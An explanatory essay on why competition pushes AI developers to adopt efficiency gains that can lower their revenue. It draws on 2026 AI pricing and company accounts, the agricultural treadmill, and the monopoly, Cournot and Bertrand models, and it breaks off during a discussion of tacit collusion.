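# How competitive pressure drives AI developers to adopt efficiency gains that reduce their own revenue

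## What the claim says and the terms it needs

On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by 80%. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cut to cheaper ways of running the company's models and says OpenAI is passing the gains on to customers. At the new price, OpenAI has to sell five times as much use of Luna to bring in the same revenue.

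Competition can deprive a business of the gain it usually expects from producing more cheaply. Suppose one AI developer (a company that trains large models and sells the use of them) finds a cheaper way to serve its customers and lowers its price. Its rivals then find the same method and match the price. Unless customers buy much more, all the developers take in less money than before. Yet any developer that had refused the improvement would have lost customers to the others. *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, raised a milder form of this worry, that a price war could slow revenue growth at the leading developers.

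### How developers earn and spend

Most of the income comes from metered use. A language model reads and writes tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word, and developers bill by the million tokens. They charge less for input tokens, the text a customer sends, than for output tokens, the text the model produces. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also counts reasoning tokens, which a model generates while it works through a problem. At launch Luna cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to the OpenAI announcement that Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. The July prices were $0.20 and $1.20. The cost of a job that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 10,000 therefore fell from 16 cents to 3.2 cents.

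Subscriptions supply most of the remaining revenue. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes directly with OpenAI, published its accounts in late October 2026 ahead of a stock market listing. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay per token, as Daily Sabah noted in *Anthropic's IPO*, and some comes from monthly plans. When customers pay a flat fee, the amount they pay depends less directly on the price of a token. In July, OpenAI kept its subscription prices the same but counted Luna use less heavily against each plan's allowance, so subscribers got more use for the same money.

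The biggest expense is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power that train new models and run existing ones, according to Hindustan Times's *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. Only $2.38 billion of that spending, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, went on serving, which means running trained models for paying customers. Training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Even with serving costs that low, the company made an operating loss of $693 million over the half-year.

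Much of this spending does not shrink when revenue does. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned investors that slower growth could leave it short of cash because its income depends largely on customer usage, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed.

### Revenue, profit, marginal cost and price takers

Revenue is price times quantity sold, and profit is revenue minus all costs. Either can rise while the other falls. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third, while an operating profit of $974 million turned into an operating loss of $567 million. The company attributed the loss mainly to the high price of computing capacity it had rented at short notice.

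Revenue can also fall while profit rises, so a drop in revenue doesn't by itself show that anyone is worse off. For example, a developer that sells 100 million tokens at $10 per million and spends $6 per million to serve them has $1,000 in revenue and $400 left after serving costs. If a better method cuts the serving cost to $2 per million, competition cuts the price to $7 per million, and customers buy 110 million tokens, revenue falls to $770 but the amount left after serving costs rises to $550.

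Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, here another million tokens. It excludes training, which costs the same however many tokens the developer sells. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) puts such one-off costs at $1 million to $400 million per model. Marginal cost covers chip time, memory bandwidth and energy. These cost less per token when the developer keeps its machines busy, but once it runs out of machines, the next million tokens can cost far more than the average million, as Anthropic's third quarter suggests.

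A price taker, such as a wheat farmer, is a seller too small to affect the market price. It can sell as much as it likes at that price but nothing above it. The large AI developers do not fit this definition. Du measured market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, which is still about what five firms of equal size would give, and the four largest sellers held 81% of the market. Companies that host open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are closer to being price takers because several of them can sell the same model.

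### What happens when the price halves

Price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in quantity bought when price falls by one percent. If it stays the same over a large price change, the arithmetic is short:

new revenue ÷ old revenue = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − elasticity)

With an elasticity of 0.5, halving the price raises the quantity sold to 141% of its old level, so revenue falls to 71%. With an elasticity of 1.5, the quantity rises to 283% and revenue to 141%. Demand is called inelastic when the elasticity is below one and elastic when it is above. An 80% price cut, like Luna's, widens the gap in revenue between the two cases.

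| Elasticity | Revenue after the price halves | Revenue after an 80% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 45% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 141% | 224% |

The elasticity of demand for the whole market is easy to confuse with the elasticity for a single seller, and the argument depends on the difference. If every developer halves its price, sales grow only as far as people want more AI. A developer that halves its price alone also takes customers from the others, so its own sales may jump. Demand can therefore be inelastic for the industry and very elastic for each firm.

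Elasticity measures only the effect of price, so one month's changes in price and sales aren't enough to estimate it. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reports that at Vercel, a platform that passes software developers' requests to many different models, the price per token fell 13.6% in July 2026, while the number of tokens rose 59% and spending rose 37%. If the lower price had caused all the growth in tokens, the elasticity would be above 3. But use of AI was already growing fast, and much of the increase would probably have happened at the old price.

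### Three kinds of efficiency gain

An efficiency gain is a change that delivers the same result at lower cost, or a better result at the same cost. For AI developers, the term covers three kinds of change, which affect revenue differently.

Developers can make each token cheaper to produce. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that OpenAI had its strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the low-level programs that run on its chips, which together with related work cut the cost of serving by 20%. Sol also improved speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. This made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Gains like these lower marginal cost, but they don't change revenue until the developer decides to pass the saving on through lower prices.

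A model can also finish the same task with fewer tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to take a more direct route through a task, and built the surrounding software to keep unneeded material out of the input of an agent, which is a model that works through many steps with tools. A customer who pays per token and needs half as many pays half as much, even if the developer doesn't cut its prices. Revenue from that customer falls at once unless the customer runs more tasks or the developer raises its price per token. Under a flat subscription, the same gain saves the developer money.

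Then there is capability per dollar of training. Du compares OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which cost about $340 million to train, with DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, at $5.4 million. DeepSeek did not get its computing more cheaply; it used less than a hundredth as much of it. Du credits the design of the model, which activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The 63-fold gap is a poor measure of the gain itself, because the comparison does not hold the two models' abilities equal. A training gain of this sort leaves the marginal cost of a token untouched, so it gives no direct reason to cut prices. It lets new competitors in, and it lets existing ones build a better model for the same budget. (DeepSeek's design happens to make serving cheaper as well, so one invention can belong under two headings.)

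### The argument in premises

Laid out in full, the claim looks like this:

1. The gain lowers a developer's cost.
2. Rivals can adopt it too, or find something as good.
3. Buyers switch to the cheaper seller.
4. Total demand is inelastic.
5. So each developer adopts the gain, and all of them end with less revenue.

The conclusion that developers adopt efficiency gains rests on different premises from the conclusion that their revenue then falls. Each developer adopts a gain because it lowers costs and because customers would leave if the developer fell behind on price. These reasons don't depend on how total demand responds. Revenue falls because demand is inelastic; if demand were elastic, developers would adopt the gains just as readily and their revenue would rise.

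Rivals can copy some gains more easily than others. OpenAI wrote its chip programs in Triton and Gluon, two open-source programming languages it maintains, and described its methods publicly. But the finished programs are its own, and a competitor without a model as good as Sol may take longer to write equivalents.

The evidence on switching is mixed. Axios, in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), reported that customers had lately become much more interested in price, and that cheap Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. On Vercel, open models handled 13% of the text in April 2026 and more than half in August, as TechCentral.ie reported in *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there, which suggests that buyers don't care about price alone. This may not last,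 as Anthropic's prospectus warns that the differences among advanced models "may narrow".

The list also omits the assumption that developers can serve everyone who wants to buy. In 2026 they could not. Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its available compute, and OpenAI wrote that demand was growing faster than capacity. Until supply catches up, a developer whose tokens become cheaper to produce can serve more of its waiting customers at the old price, which raises its revenue.

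### Less revenue than what?

"Reduces revenue" needs a baseline. It could mean that the developer earns less than it does today, less than it would if it alone didn't adopt the efficiency gain, or less than it would if no developer adopted it. In the same market, the claim can be true against one baseline and false against another.

Two hypothetical developers have similar models, and each has revenue of $500 million a year. Over the next year, demand doubles at any given price because people find new uses for AI. An efficiency gain also lets both developers halve their prices, and the price elasticity of total demand is 0.5. If only one developer cuts its price, the other keeps a fifth of the customers it would otherwise have had.

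| Situation | One developer's revenue |
|---|---|
| Today | $500 million |
| Next year, both adopt and cut prices | $707 million |
| Next year, it alone holds back | $200 million |
| Next year, both hold back | $1,000 million |

Adoption coincides with a 41% rise in revenue from today's level. Adopting earns a developer $507 million more than holding back alone, and this comparison drives each developer's decision because it can choose only for itself. But each developer earns 29% less than it would if both had held back. Only this last comparison supports the claim that competition made the developers adopt something that lowered their revenue, and it never appears in anyone's accounts. In a market that is not growing, today's revenue equals the revenue from joint restraint, which may be why people confuse the two. If the elasticity were 1.5 instead of 0.5, each developer would earn $1,414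 million by adopting, and the claim would fail on all three comparisons.

Public arguments about AI prices mostly use today as the baseline. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, told TechCentral.ie that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace. He may well be right, but developers could still be losing a lot of revenue compared with what they could have earned by setting prices together. Anthropic provides a small example. Nolan reported that price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, while total revenue grew by more than $5 billion. The $600 million is not a measure of the revenue lost to competition, because some customers would have bought less at the old prices, and how much less would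 have depended on what Anthropic's rivals were charging.

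## Why price takers adopt what lowers everyone's revenue

There is more than a century of data on farmers who all adopt better methods and then see prices fall. In his 1958 book *Farm Prices, Myth and Reality*, the American agricultural economist Willard Cochrane called this pattern a treadmill, because farmers had to keep improving to stay where they were. The farmers he described are price takers, and companies that host the same open-weight model nearly are too.

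The treadmill starts when a few farmers try a new method, such as a better seed. Their cost per bushel falls while the price stays the same, so they make extra money. Others follow, total output grows, and the price drops, because people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper. The old method now barely pays, so the average farmer has to switch too. The last farmers to change lose money, many of them give up, and more successful neighbours take over their land. The process repeats when another new method appears.

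Cochrane and Richard Levins wrote in "The Treadmill Revisited" (1996) that average farmers have to adopt new technology "if they are to survive at all" (quoted in Blank 2018, *The Profit Problem of American Agriculture*). Farmers have an incentive to adopt at every stage, because a farmer who cannot affect the price gains by cutting costs, whatever the price is (Fulton 2005, *Farmers as Price Takers*).

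### A thousand sellers

Suppose 1,000 sellers each make 100 units at a cost of $8 a unit and sell them at $10. Each has revenue of $1,000 and a profit of $200. A new technique raises a seller's output by 20% and cuts its unit cost to $5.50, so its total cost falls from $800 to $660. The price elasticity of total demand is 0.5, so if all the sellers adopt it, the price has to fall to $6.94 (10 ÷ 1.2²) for buyers to take the extra output.

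| Share of sellers that have adopted | Price | Adopter's revenue | Adopter's profit | Holdout's revenue | Holdout's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first | $10.00 | $1,200 | $540 | $1,000 | $200 |
| 25% | $9.07 | $1,088 | $428 | $907 | $107 |
| 50% | $8.26 | $992 | $332 | $826 | $26 |
| 75% | $7.56 | $907 | $247 | $756 | −$44 |
| All (or all but one) | $6.94 | $833 | $173 | $694 | −$106 |

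In every row, the adopter does better than the holdout. It sells 20 more units at the going price and spends $140 less, a gain of $340 for the first adopter and $279 for the last. Economists call adoption a dominant strategy here because it is best for each seller whatever the others do. But once every seller has adopted, each has 17% less revenue than at the start and slightly less profit.

The first adopter adds 20 units to a market of 100,000, which lowers the price by about 0.4 cents. Its own revenue still rises by almost $200. The other 999 sellers lose about 40 cents each, too little for any of them to notice, but together they lose about $400, so the industry's total revenue falls by about $200. In this example, adopting never lowers a seller's own revenue, which falls only because the other sellers adopt.

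Adopting early is still profitable. Adopters make more than the original $200 until about 91% of sellers have switched, while holdouts start losing money at about 59%. If the changeover takes ten years, early adopters earn extra profit for most of that time. The fall in price depends on the extra output. A technique that only cut costs would leave the price at $10 until sellers expanded or new ones entered.

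Sellers who could earn $200 in another business won't all stay for a profit of $173. About 16 of the 1,000 leave, the price recovers to $7.17, and the remaining 984 earn $200 again, on revenue of $860 each. Teigen's simulation in *Agricultural Policy, Technology Adoption, and Farm Structure*, a 1988 report for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), had much the same result: fewer farms, more output, lower costs and about the same profit per farm as before.

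### Land and the gains that farmers lose

Buyers get much of the benefit through lower prices, but Cochrane thought landowners could get some too. In a 1965 summary that Teigen quotes, he wrote that farmers lose their gains through falling product prices, rising land prices or both. When a new method makes an acre more profitable, farmers bid against each other for land until the rent or purchase price absorbs the extra profit. Farmers who already own land gain from this, but those who rent or buy later pay for it. Companies that host AI models would bid up the price of chips in the same way.

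Government support can also end up in the price of land. According to *The agricultural treadmill* (Hansen, 2019), Levins and Cochrane added this point in 1996. Subsidies offset part of the fall in crop prices, but farmers then paid more for land, so their costs rose. *Reflections on Agricultural R&D, Productivity, and the Data Constraint* (Alston, 2017) estimates that about 25 cents of each dollar of US farm subsidy in 2006 went to landlords and 50 cents to farmers.

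*Factors affecting farmland values* (1969) found that the value of farmland had more than quadrupled since 1940, and that after the early 1950s it rose without a matching rise in net farm income. New technology was only one of the explanations the study considered, along with government payments, the enlargement of farms and hopes of selling the land for more later. Landowners don't necessarily gain from the treadmill, though. Teigen also built examples in which land prices fall, because the drop in crop prices reduces the demand for acreage by more than the new method raises it.

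### What happened to farm prices

Between 1913 and 2004, the inflation-adjusted price of US corn fell by an average of 1.79% a year and that of wheat by 1.64%, according to Fulton. Ates (2024), in *Inflation-adjusted price indices for corn, wheat, and soybeans show long-term declines*, links the fall to rising productivity.

A USDA analysis in HortiDaily's *US Agricultural productivity up, real price of outputs down* found that US farm productivity rose by 152% between 1948 and 2015, while the real price of farm output fell by nearly 65%. If real input prices had stayed constant, that productivity growth would have cut the cost per unit by 60%. By this rough estimate, farmers passed the whole gain on to their buyers.

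A study of US prices since 1912 on the agricultural economics site farmdoc daily finds that real crop prices stopped falling around 1990 and showed no trend over the next 30 years, when world supply and demand for crops were more tightly balanced. The treadmill lowers prices only while output grows faster than demand. Hansen cites a similar criticism, that Cochrane's theory assumes demand grows slowly but biofuels and livestock have kept using more crops.

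### Revenue rose and farmers' income did not

The claim that the treadmill lowers revenue is false for American agriculture as a whole if revenue is compared with past levels. Alston reports that the value of US farm output rose from $140 billion in 1929 to $363 billion in 2016, in 2009 dollars, while farmers' net income fell slightly, from $62 billion to $61 billion. Over the same years, the US population grew from 122 million to more than 320 million and average income rose about sixfold. Farm revenue therefore only kept pace with population, at a little over $1,100 per person in both years, and farmers kept a much smaller share of it.

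Alston concludes that innovation made farmers as a group worse off, partly on the evidence that their income fell fastest when productivity grew fastest, especially from 1950 to 1980. The timing is suggestive, but farm income had reached almost $130 billion in 1948 after a wartime boom in demand, so some of the later fall would have come without new technology.

The number of farmers also fell, and those who stayed earn far more on average than farmers did 80 years ago. Gardner (2006), in *American Agriculture in the Twentieth Century*, found that the farms still operating in 2000 had far higher income and wealth than farms in farming's "golden age", even relative to the rest of the population. But according to Blank, about two-thirds of individual farmers and ranchers lose money on their production each year.

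### Is demand inelastic?

Whether revenue falls depends on how many farmers adopt. Alston estimates the elasticity of demand for US farm output at 1.83. Demand is this elastic because foreign buyers switch to American crops when those crops get cheaper. Worldwide demand for farm products is highly inelastic. If the thousand sellers in the example faced an elasticity of 1.83 and all adopted the invention, the price would fall only to $9.05 and each seller's revenue would rise to $1,086. An invention can therefore raise American farmers' revenue while only they have it, then lower all farmers' revenue once the rest of the world has copied it.

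Higher revenue may still not reach farmers, who mainly contribute their own labour and land. New technology has reduced the need for both. Alston calculates that changes since 1949 cut the land needed to produce 2007's output by 73% and the labour by 71%. He estimates that the elasticity must be about 1.2 to keep farmers' income from falling. His estimate for the United States is well above that, so the argument that American farmers lost out has to rest on the income record and on foreign farmers adopting the technology too.

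Dewbre, Lenaerts and colleagues were more optimistic in *Understanding the Impact of Agricultural Productivity on Farm Income*. They simulated a 10% productivity gain for Mexican maize and dry beans 1,000 times, using different plausible elasticities each time, and farm income rose on average for both crops. But they modelled a gain in the productivity of inputs that farmers buy, rather than one that replaces farmers' own labour and land. Their model also lets imports respond to the domestic price, which limits the price fall when Mexican farmers grow more.

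### Who can copy, and who leaves

Farmers can copy each other more easily than most businesses can. Weltagrarbericht's *Historical Analysis of the Effectiveness of AKST Systems in Promoting Innovation*, part of an international assessment of agriculture, gives hybrid maize in Iowa as the classic case. It spread slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelled off once everyone who could use it had it. Even moving into organic food gave farmers little protection from falling prices. Hansen found that the prices Danish farmers received for organic milk and eggs fell between 2000 and 2019, much as they did for conventional milk and eggs. Conversion takes years, but any farmer who sees better earnings in organic production can eventually switch.

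Some farmers could not adopt new techniques for reasons unrelated to how well they farmed. Black farmers fell from 14% of US farm operators in 1920 to 4% in 1969, and Hutchins and De Marinis (2025) argue in *King and Cochrane* that policies on land, education and financial assistance worsened their position. Such exclusion helps those who do adopt. In the example, if a quarter of the sellers can't get the technique, the others make a profit of $247 instead of $173.

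The number of farms in the United States fell from a peak of 6.81 million in 1935 to 1.88 million in 2024, according to *Number of U.S. farms continues slow decline* (Keller and Kassel, 2025). It fell by another 15,000 in 2025, according to *Number of U.S. Farms Shrank by 15,000 in 2025* (Farm Policy News, 2026). Low prices did not drive out all of these farmers. *Farming and Farm Income* (USDA Economic Research Service, 2026) attributes the steep early decline both to productivity and to better opportunities for work off the farm. Teigen notes that more than a million farms, half of all those harvesting corn, gave up the crop between 1959 and 1964, in the five years after the switch to hybrid seed was complete.

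When a farmer leaves, though, the land usually stays in use. USDA Economic Research Service's *Commodity Prices Vary More than U.S. Cropland Acreage* reports that real prices of the major crops fell by more than 60% between 1980 and 2002, while the area used for crops shrank by only about 6%. Farmland has few other uses that pay as well, and neighbouring farmers want it. So when thousands of farmers leave, the price recovers much less than it would if their land went out of production.

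### When adoption helps those who do not adopt

On the treadmill, adopters hurt everyone else by producing more. *AI Adoption in a Competitive Market* (Gans, 2022) describes a technology that can have the opposite effect. Gans treats AI as a way for ordinary businesses to predict demand. The firms in his model are price takers and have to hire workers before they know whether demand will be strong or weak. Without AI, a firm hires for average demand and produces the same amount every time. AI lets it produce more when the price will be high and less when it will be low, which raises its profit even if its average output doesn't change.

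The effect on firms without AI depends on whether adopters cut output more when prices are low than they raise it when prices are high. Output in the model equals labour raised to the power α, with capital fixed, so when α is small, extra workers soon add little. A firm with AI chooses an output proportional to the price raised to the power α/(1 − α). If α is below ½, this exponent is below one, and a price below the average reduces output by more than a price equally far above it raises output. Adopters then produce less on average, the average price rises, and firms without AI earn more. If α is above ½, average output rises and firms without AI lose, as they do on the treadmill. If α is exactly ½, other firms' adoption doesn't affect them.

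Even then, the pressure to adopt weakens as AI spreads. In Gans's example with α at ½, suppose strong and weak demand are equally likely. Before any firm adopts, the price is 1.5 when demand is strong and 0.5 when it is weak, and a firm earns 0.25 on average. The first adopter earns 0.3125, or 25% more. But each further adopter produces more when the price is high and less when it is low, which brings the two prices closer together and makes predicting them less valuable. Once every firm has AI, the prices are 1.33 and 0.67, and having AI is worth only 11% of a non-adopter's profit. If the prediction tool cost 16% of that profit, half the firms would buy it and the rest would have no reason to.

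With α below ½, firms also have less reason to adopt as others do, even though they would earn more in total if more of them adopted. Gans adds another reason to wait. Firms with AI hire more when they expect strong demand, which can push up wages, and a firm without AI can sometimes infer from higher wages that demand will be strong. This model would fit an AI host that forecast its traffic to decide how many chips to rent, but a host that found a way to get more tokens out of the same chips would still face the treadmill.

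Gans's exception holds only while each firm's capital is fixed. When AI makes an industry more profitable, investment flows in until the extra profit is gone. In his long-run result, the average price is lower than it would have been without AI, whatever the value of α.

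## One seller, or a few selling the same thing

A monopolist, the only seller in its market, sets its own price, whereas each farmer on the treadmill takes the price as given. If the monopolist charges every buyer the same price, cheaper production can't lower its revenue.

A monopolist has to cut its price a little on all its units to sell one more. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) defines marginal revenue as the resulting change in total revenue. The firm expands output until marginal revenue has fallen to marginal cost. It never produces a unit that would reduce its revenue, because it would also have to pay to make that unit.

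Suppose the cost of a unit falls from c₀ to c₁. Let q₀ and q₁ be the monopolist's most profitable quantities at each cost, and R(q) its revenue from selling q units. At the new cost it prefers q₁ to q₀, so:

R(q₁) − c₁q₁ ≥ R(q₀) − c₁q₀

R(q₁) − R(q₀) ≥ c₁(q₁ − q₀) ≥ 0

The last step relies on q₁ ≥ q₀. Baldenius and Reichelstein (2000) show this in *Comparative statics of monopoly pricing* with the same kind of argument. The firm preferred q₀ at the old cost, which gives a second inequality. Adding it to the first gives (c₀ − c₁)(q₁ − q₀) ≥ 0.

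An example shows how much depends on competition. Suppose buyers want 10 − p units at a price of p dollars, and the cost of producing a unit falls from $6 to $2.

| Unit cost | Monopolist's price | Monopolist's revenue | Price if rivals compete it down to cost | Industry revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $8 | $16 | $6 | $24 |
| $2 | $6 | $24 | $2 | $16 |

With the same buyers and technology, the monopolist's revenue rises by half while the competitive industry's falls by a third. Even if production cost nothing, the monopolist would not charge less than $5. So when cheaper production lowers an industry's revenue, competition must be holding the price below what a monopolist would charge.

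The proof assumes that demand stays the same and that the firm maximizes its current profit. A monopolist that kept its price low to win users for later, or to discourage new competitors, could lose revenue for a while. A monopolist may also have less reason than a firm facing competition to look for the improvement, which economists call Arrow's replacement effect.

### A model that needs fewer tokens

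When a model finishes the same task with fewer tokens, a monopolist can raise its price per token to make up for selling fewer of them.

Suppose a task takes 10,000 tokens. At $10 per million tokens, the customer pays 10 cents and the developer spends 4 cents serving it. A new model needs only 5,000 tokens, so the serving cost drops to 2 cents. If the developer kept the old price per token, it would collect 5 cents a task and make a profit of 3 cents. If it doubled the price to $20 per million, the customer would still pay 10 cents and have no reason to run fewer tasks, and the developer's profit would be 8 cents a task, up from 6 with the old model. Keeping the old price would be more profitable only if customers then ran more than about 2.7 times as many tasks.

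A developer with close rivals has less freedom to set its price. If the rivals have no equivalent method, it can still charge $20 to customers who compare the cost of a finished task, but customers who compare price lists will see that it charges twice as much as everyone else. Once the rivals also need only 5,000 tokens, one of them can offer the task for 9 cents and another for 8, and the developer has to cut its price too or lose the work.

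### Four firms that choose how much to supply

Most large AI developers have some control over their prices but also face competitors. To describe a market with a few large sellers, economists often use a model that the French mathematician Antoine Cournot published in 1838. In this model, each firm decides how much to supply based on what it expects the others to supply, and the price settles at the level where buyers will buy the total. The market is in equilibrium when no firm could increase its profit by changing only its own quantity.

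The model suits industries where firms build capacity first and then sell all of it. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, names chemicals and paper as industries where capacity matters most. AI developers likewise have to secure chips and power before they can sell more tokens.

In this example, four firms sell the same product. Buyers want 100/√p units at a price of p dollars, so the price elasticity of demand is 0.5. A unit costs $1 to produce, or 50 cents for a firm that has adopted a new method. Adoption is free and there are no fixed costs. The table gives the equilibrium for each possible number of adopters, with revenue and profit in dollars per firm.

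| Number of adopters | Price | Adopter's revenue | Adopter's profit | Holdout's revenue | Holdout's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | – | – | 35.4 | 17.7 |
| One | 1.75 | 47.2 | 33.7 | 28.3 | 12.1 |
| Two | 1.50 | 40.8 | 27.2 | 20.4 | 6.8 |
| Three | 1.25 | 33.5 | 20.1 | 11.2 | 2.2 |
| All four | 1.00 | 25.0 | 12.5 | – | – |

To decide whether to adopt, a firm compares its profit as a holdout with its profit as an adopter one row further down. If none of its rivals has adopted, adopting raises its profit from $17.7 to $33.7. If one has, the profit rises from $12.1 to $27.2, if two have, from $6.8 to $20.1, and if all three have, from $2.2 to $12.5. Adoption is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the more profitable choice whatever the rivals do. But the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, because when all four adopt, each earns a profit of $12.5 instead of the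 $17.7 it would earn if none did, and its revenue falls from $35.4 to $25.

Each of these firms, unlike a wheat farmer, can see its own effect on the price. The price falls by 25 cents whenever one of them adopts. The adopter accepts the lower price on its own sales because it takes so many sales from the others. The first adopter's profit rises by $16.1, while its three rivals lose $16.6 between them, so most of its gain comes at their expense. The last adopter gains $10.3 and costs the others $22.9.

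### Why elasticity decides the outcome

A Cournot firm with a quarter of the market acts as if the elasticity of demand were four times its true value. When it expands, the price falls for everyone, but only a quarter of the loss lands on its own sales. In the example the firm therefore behaves as though it faced an elasticity of 2, even though total demand is inelastic. For n identical firms, the equilibrium price is:

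price = unit cost ÷ (1 − 1/(n × elasticity))

With four firms and an elasticity of 0.5, the price is twice the unit cost, so halving the cost halves the price. Total revenue then falls if the elasticity is below one and rises if it is above one. Profit moves in the same direction because, with a constant elasticity, it stays the same share of revenue (here, half). If the elasticity were 1.5, the same cost cut would raise each firm's revenue and profit by 41%, so there would be no dilemma.

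The formula only works if n times the elasticity is greater than one. A monopolist facing an elasticity of 0.5 at every price would do best by raising its price without limit. Real buyers stop buying if the price gets high enough, so demand can be inelastic over a range of prices but not at every price.

The economist Jesús Seade worked out the general case in *Prices, Profits and Taxes in Oligopoly* (1983) and published a fuller version as *Profitable cost increases and the shifting of taxation* (1985). He found that, for identical firms with constant unit costs and a constant elasticity of demand, a cost increase that hits every firm in the industry, such as a tax or higher fuel prices, raises profits exactly when the elasticity is below one. This holds regardless of the number of firms or how aggressively they compete, provided that the market has a stable equilibrium. A cost cut has the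 opposite effect, so under the same condition, an industry loses from an improvement that all its firms share.

This happens because competing firms produce more than would be best for them as a group. A cost increase makes them all produce less, which, in Seade's words, "imposes upon them the collusion" they could not arrange themselves. A cost cut makes them all produce more, which takes them further from the output a monopolist would choose.

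Seade's example was the seven largest oil companies, whose profits jumped after the price of crude rose in 1973. Demand for fuel was very inelastic at first. Over the following years buyers found ways to use less, and the companies' profits fell back. Seade had no detailed figures to support this example and did not present it as a serious study of the oil industry.

The condition for profit holds less reliably than the condition for revenue, because profit also depends on how quickly the elasticity changes as the price moves. Suppose four Cournot firms face the straight-line demand from the monopoly example, 10 − p, and their unit cost falls from $2 to $1. The price falls from $3.60 to $2.80 and total revenue from $23.0 to $20.2, but total profit rises from $10.2 to $13.0. Along a straight line, demand becomes less elastic as the price falls, so the firms pass on less of the saving than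 they would if the elasticity stayed constant. So an estimate that demand for AI is inelastic at today's prices would not be enough to show that developers lose profit from sharing an improvement.

### Large firms and firms that leave

Kimmel (1992), in *Effects of Cost Changes on Oligopolists' Profits*, found that whether a particular firm gains depends partly on its market share. Seade thought that his result also held for firms of different sizes, but the four-firm example supports Kimmel. When only one firm has adopted the improvement and has 36% of the market, cutting every firm's unit cost by another 10 cents lowers the three smaller firms' profits from $12.1 to $10.9 each but raises the leader's from $33.7 to $34.3. The leader's revenue falls by about a dollar, but its costs fall by more. A large developer could therefore profit from an improvement that it shared with everyone, even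 if its smaller rivals lost.

Suppose each of the four firms also has a fixed cost of $14, such as the cost of training a model. Before the new method arrives, each makes a profit of $3.7 after paying this cost. Once all four have adopted the method, each loses $1.5, so one eventually leaves. The price then rises from $1 to $1.50, and each of the remaining three makes a profit of $13.2 on revenue of $40.8. The industry's revenue is still 13% lower than at the start, but each remaining firm's revenue is 15% higher. In a market with high fixed costs, a developer might therefore welcome a price war that made every firm lose money, if it expected a competitor to leave first.

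### When firms compete on price

In 1883 another French mathematician, Joseph Bertrand, objected that firms usually choose prices, not quantities. If sellers offer identical goods and customers buy from the cheapest, any seller can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the others. Even two sellers will therefore keep undercutting each other until the price equals marginal cost.

If the four firms in the example compete in this way, the price starts at $1, and each firm has revenue of $25 and makes no profit. The first to adopt the new method can charge just under $1, sell to everyone, and make about $50 on revenue of about $100, three times what the first adopter gains in the Cournot version. As soon as one rival copies the method, the price drops to 50 cents and the first adopter's profit disappears. When all four have it, each has revenue of $17.7 and again makes no profit.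 Total revenue has fallen by 29%, the same proportion as before, but this time buyers get all of the benefit.

A rival that copies the efficiency gain wins customers but no profit, because it too ends up selling at cost. If copying cost anything, it would not be worth doing, and the leader would keep the market. Kolay (2026), in *On cost-cutting incentives*, similarly finds that tougher competition between equal firms can raise or lower what a firm gains by cutting its costs. Competitive pressure pushes every firm to adopt efficiency gains only if copying is cheap or if rivals still make some profit after catching up.

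Strict price competition would also leave developers with no money to pay for training. It better describes competition among companies that host the same open-weight model, since they don't have to recover that cost. He and colleagues argue that ordinary tokens are becoming priced like a commodity, and that a cheap release limits what other developers can charge even if they lose no customers to it. They expect developers to keep profiting from things that make it hard to switch, such as a developer's own format for connecting its model to other software.

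A shortage of computing capacity also keeps prices up. A developer whose chips are all busy can't serve its rivals' customers, so it gains nothing by undercutting those rivals. *A Contribution Margin Approach to Imperfect Competition* (Bontems, 2026) finds that firms pass on less of a cost change when their marginal cost rises with output, as it does when each additional chip is more expensive than the last. Prices may stay up while the shortage lasts and then fall quickly.

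### Could the firms hold back together?

If the four Cournot firms could agree on anything, they would all adopt the new method and keep selling the old quantity at $2. Each would then make $26.5, compared with $17.7 if none adopted it. A group of firms that can control its prices wants lower costs for the same reason a monopolist does. Rejecting an improvement makes sense only for firms that have no other way to avoid competing the price down.

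Firms can sometimes keep prices high without any agreement if each expects a price cut to set off a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion. Ivaldi and colleagues calculate when it can last among n firms that sell identical goods and set prices repeatedly. A firm that keeps the high price receives 1/n of the group's profit every period, while a firm that undercuts the others receives all of the profit once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the high price pays if a dollar of profit next period is worth at least 1 − 1/n dollars today, which is 50 cents for two firms and 75 cents for four.

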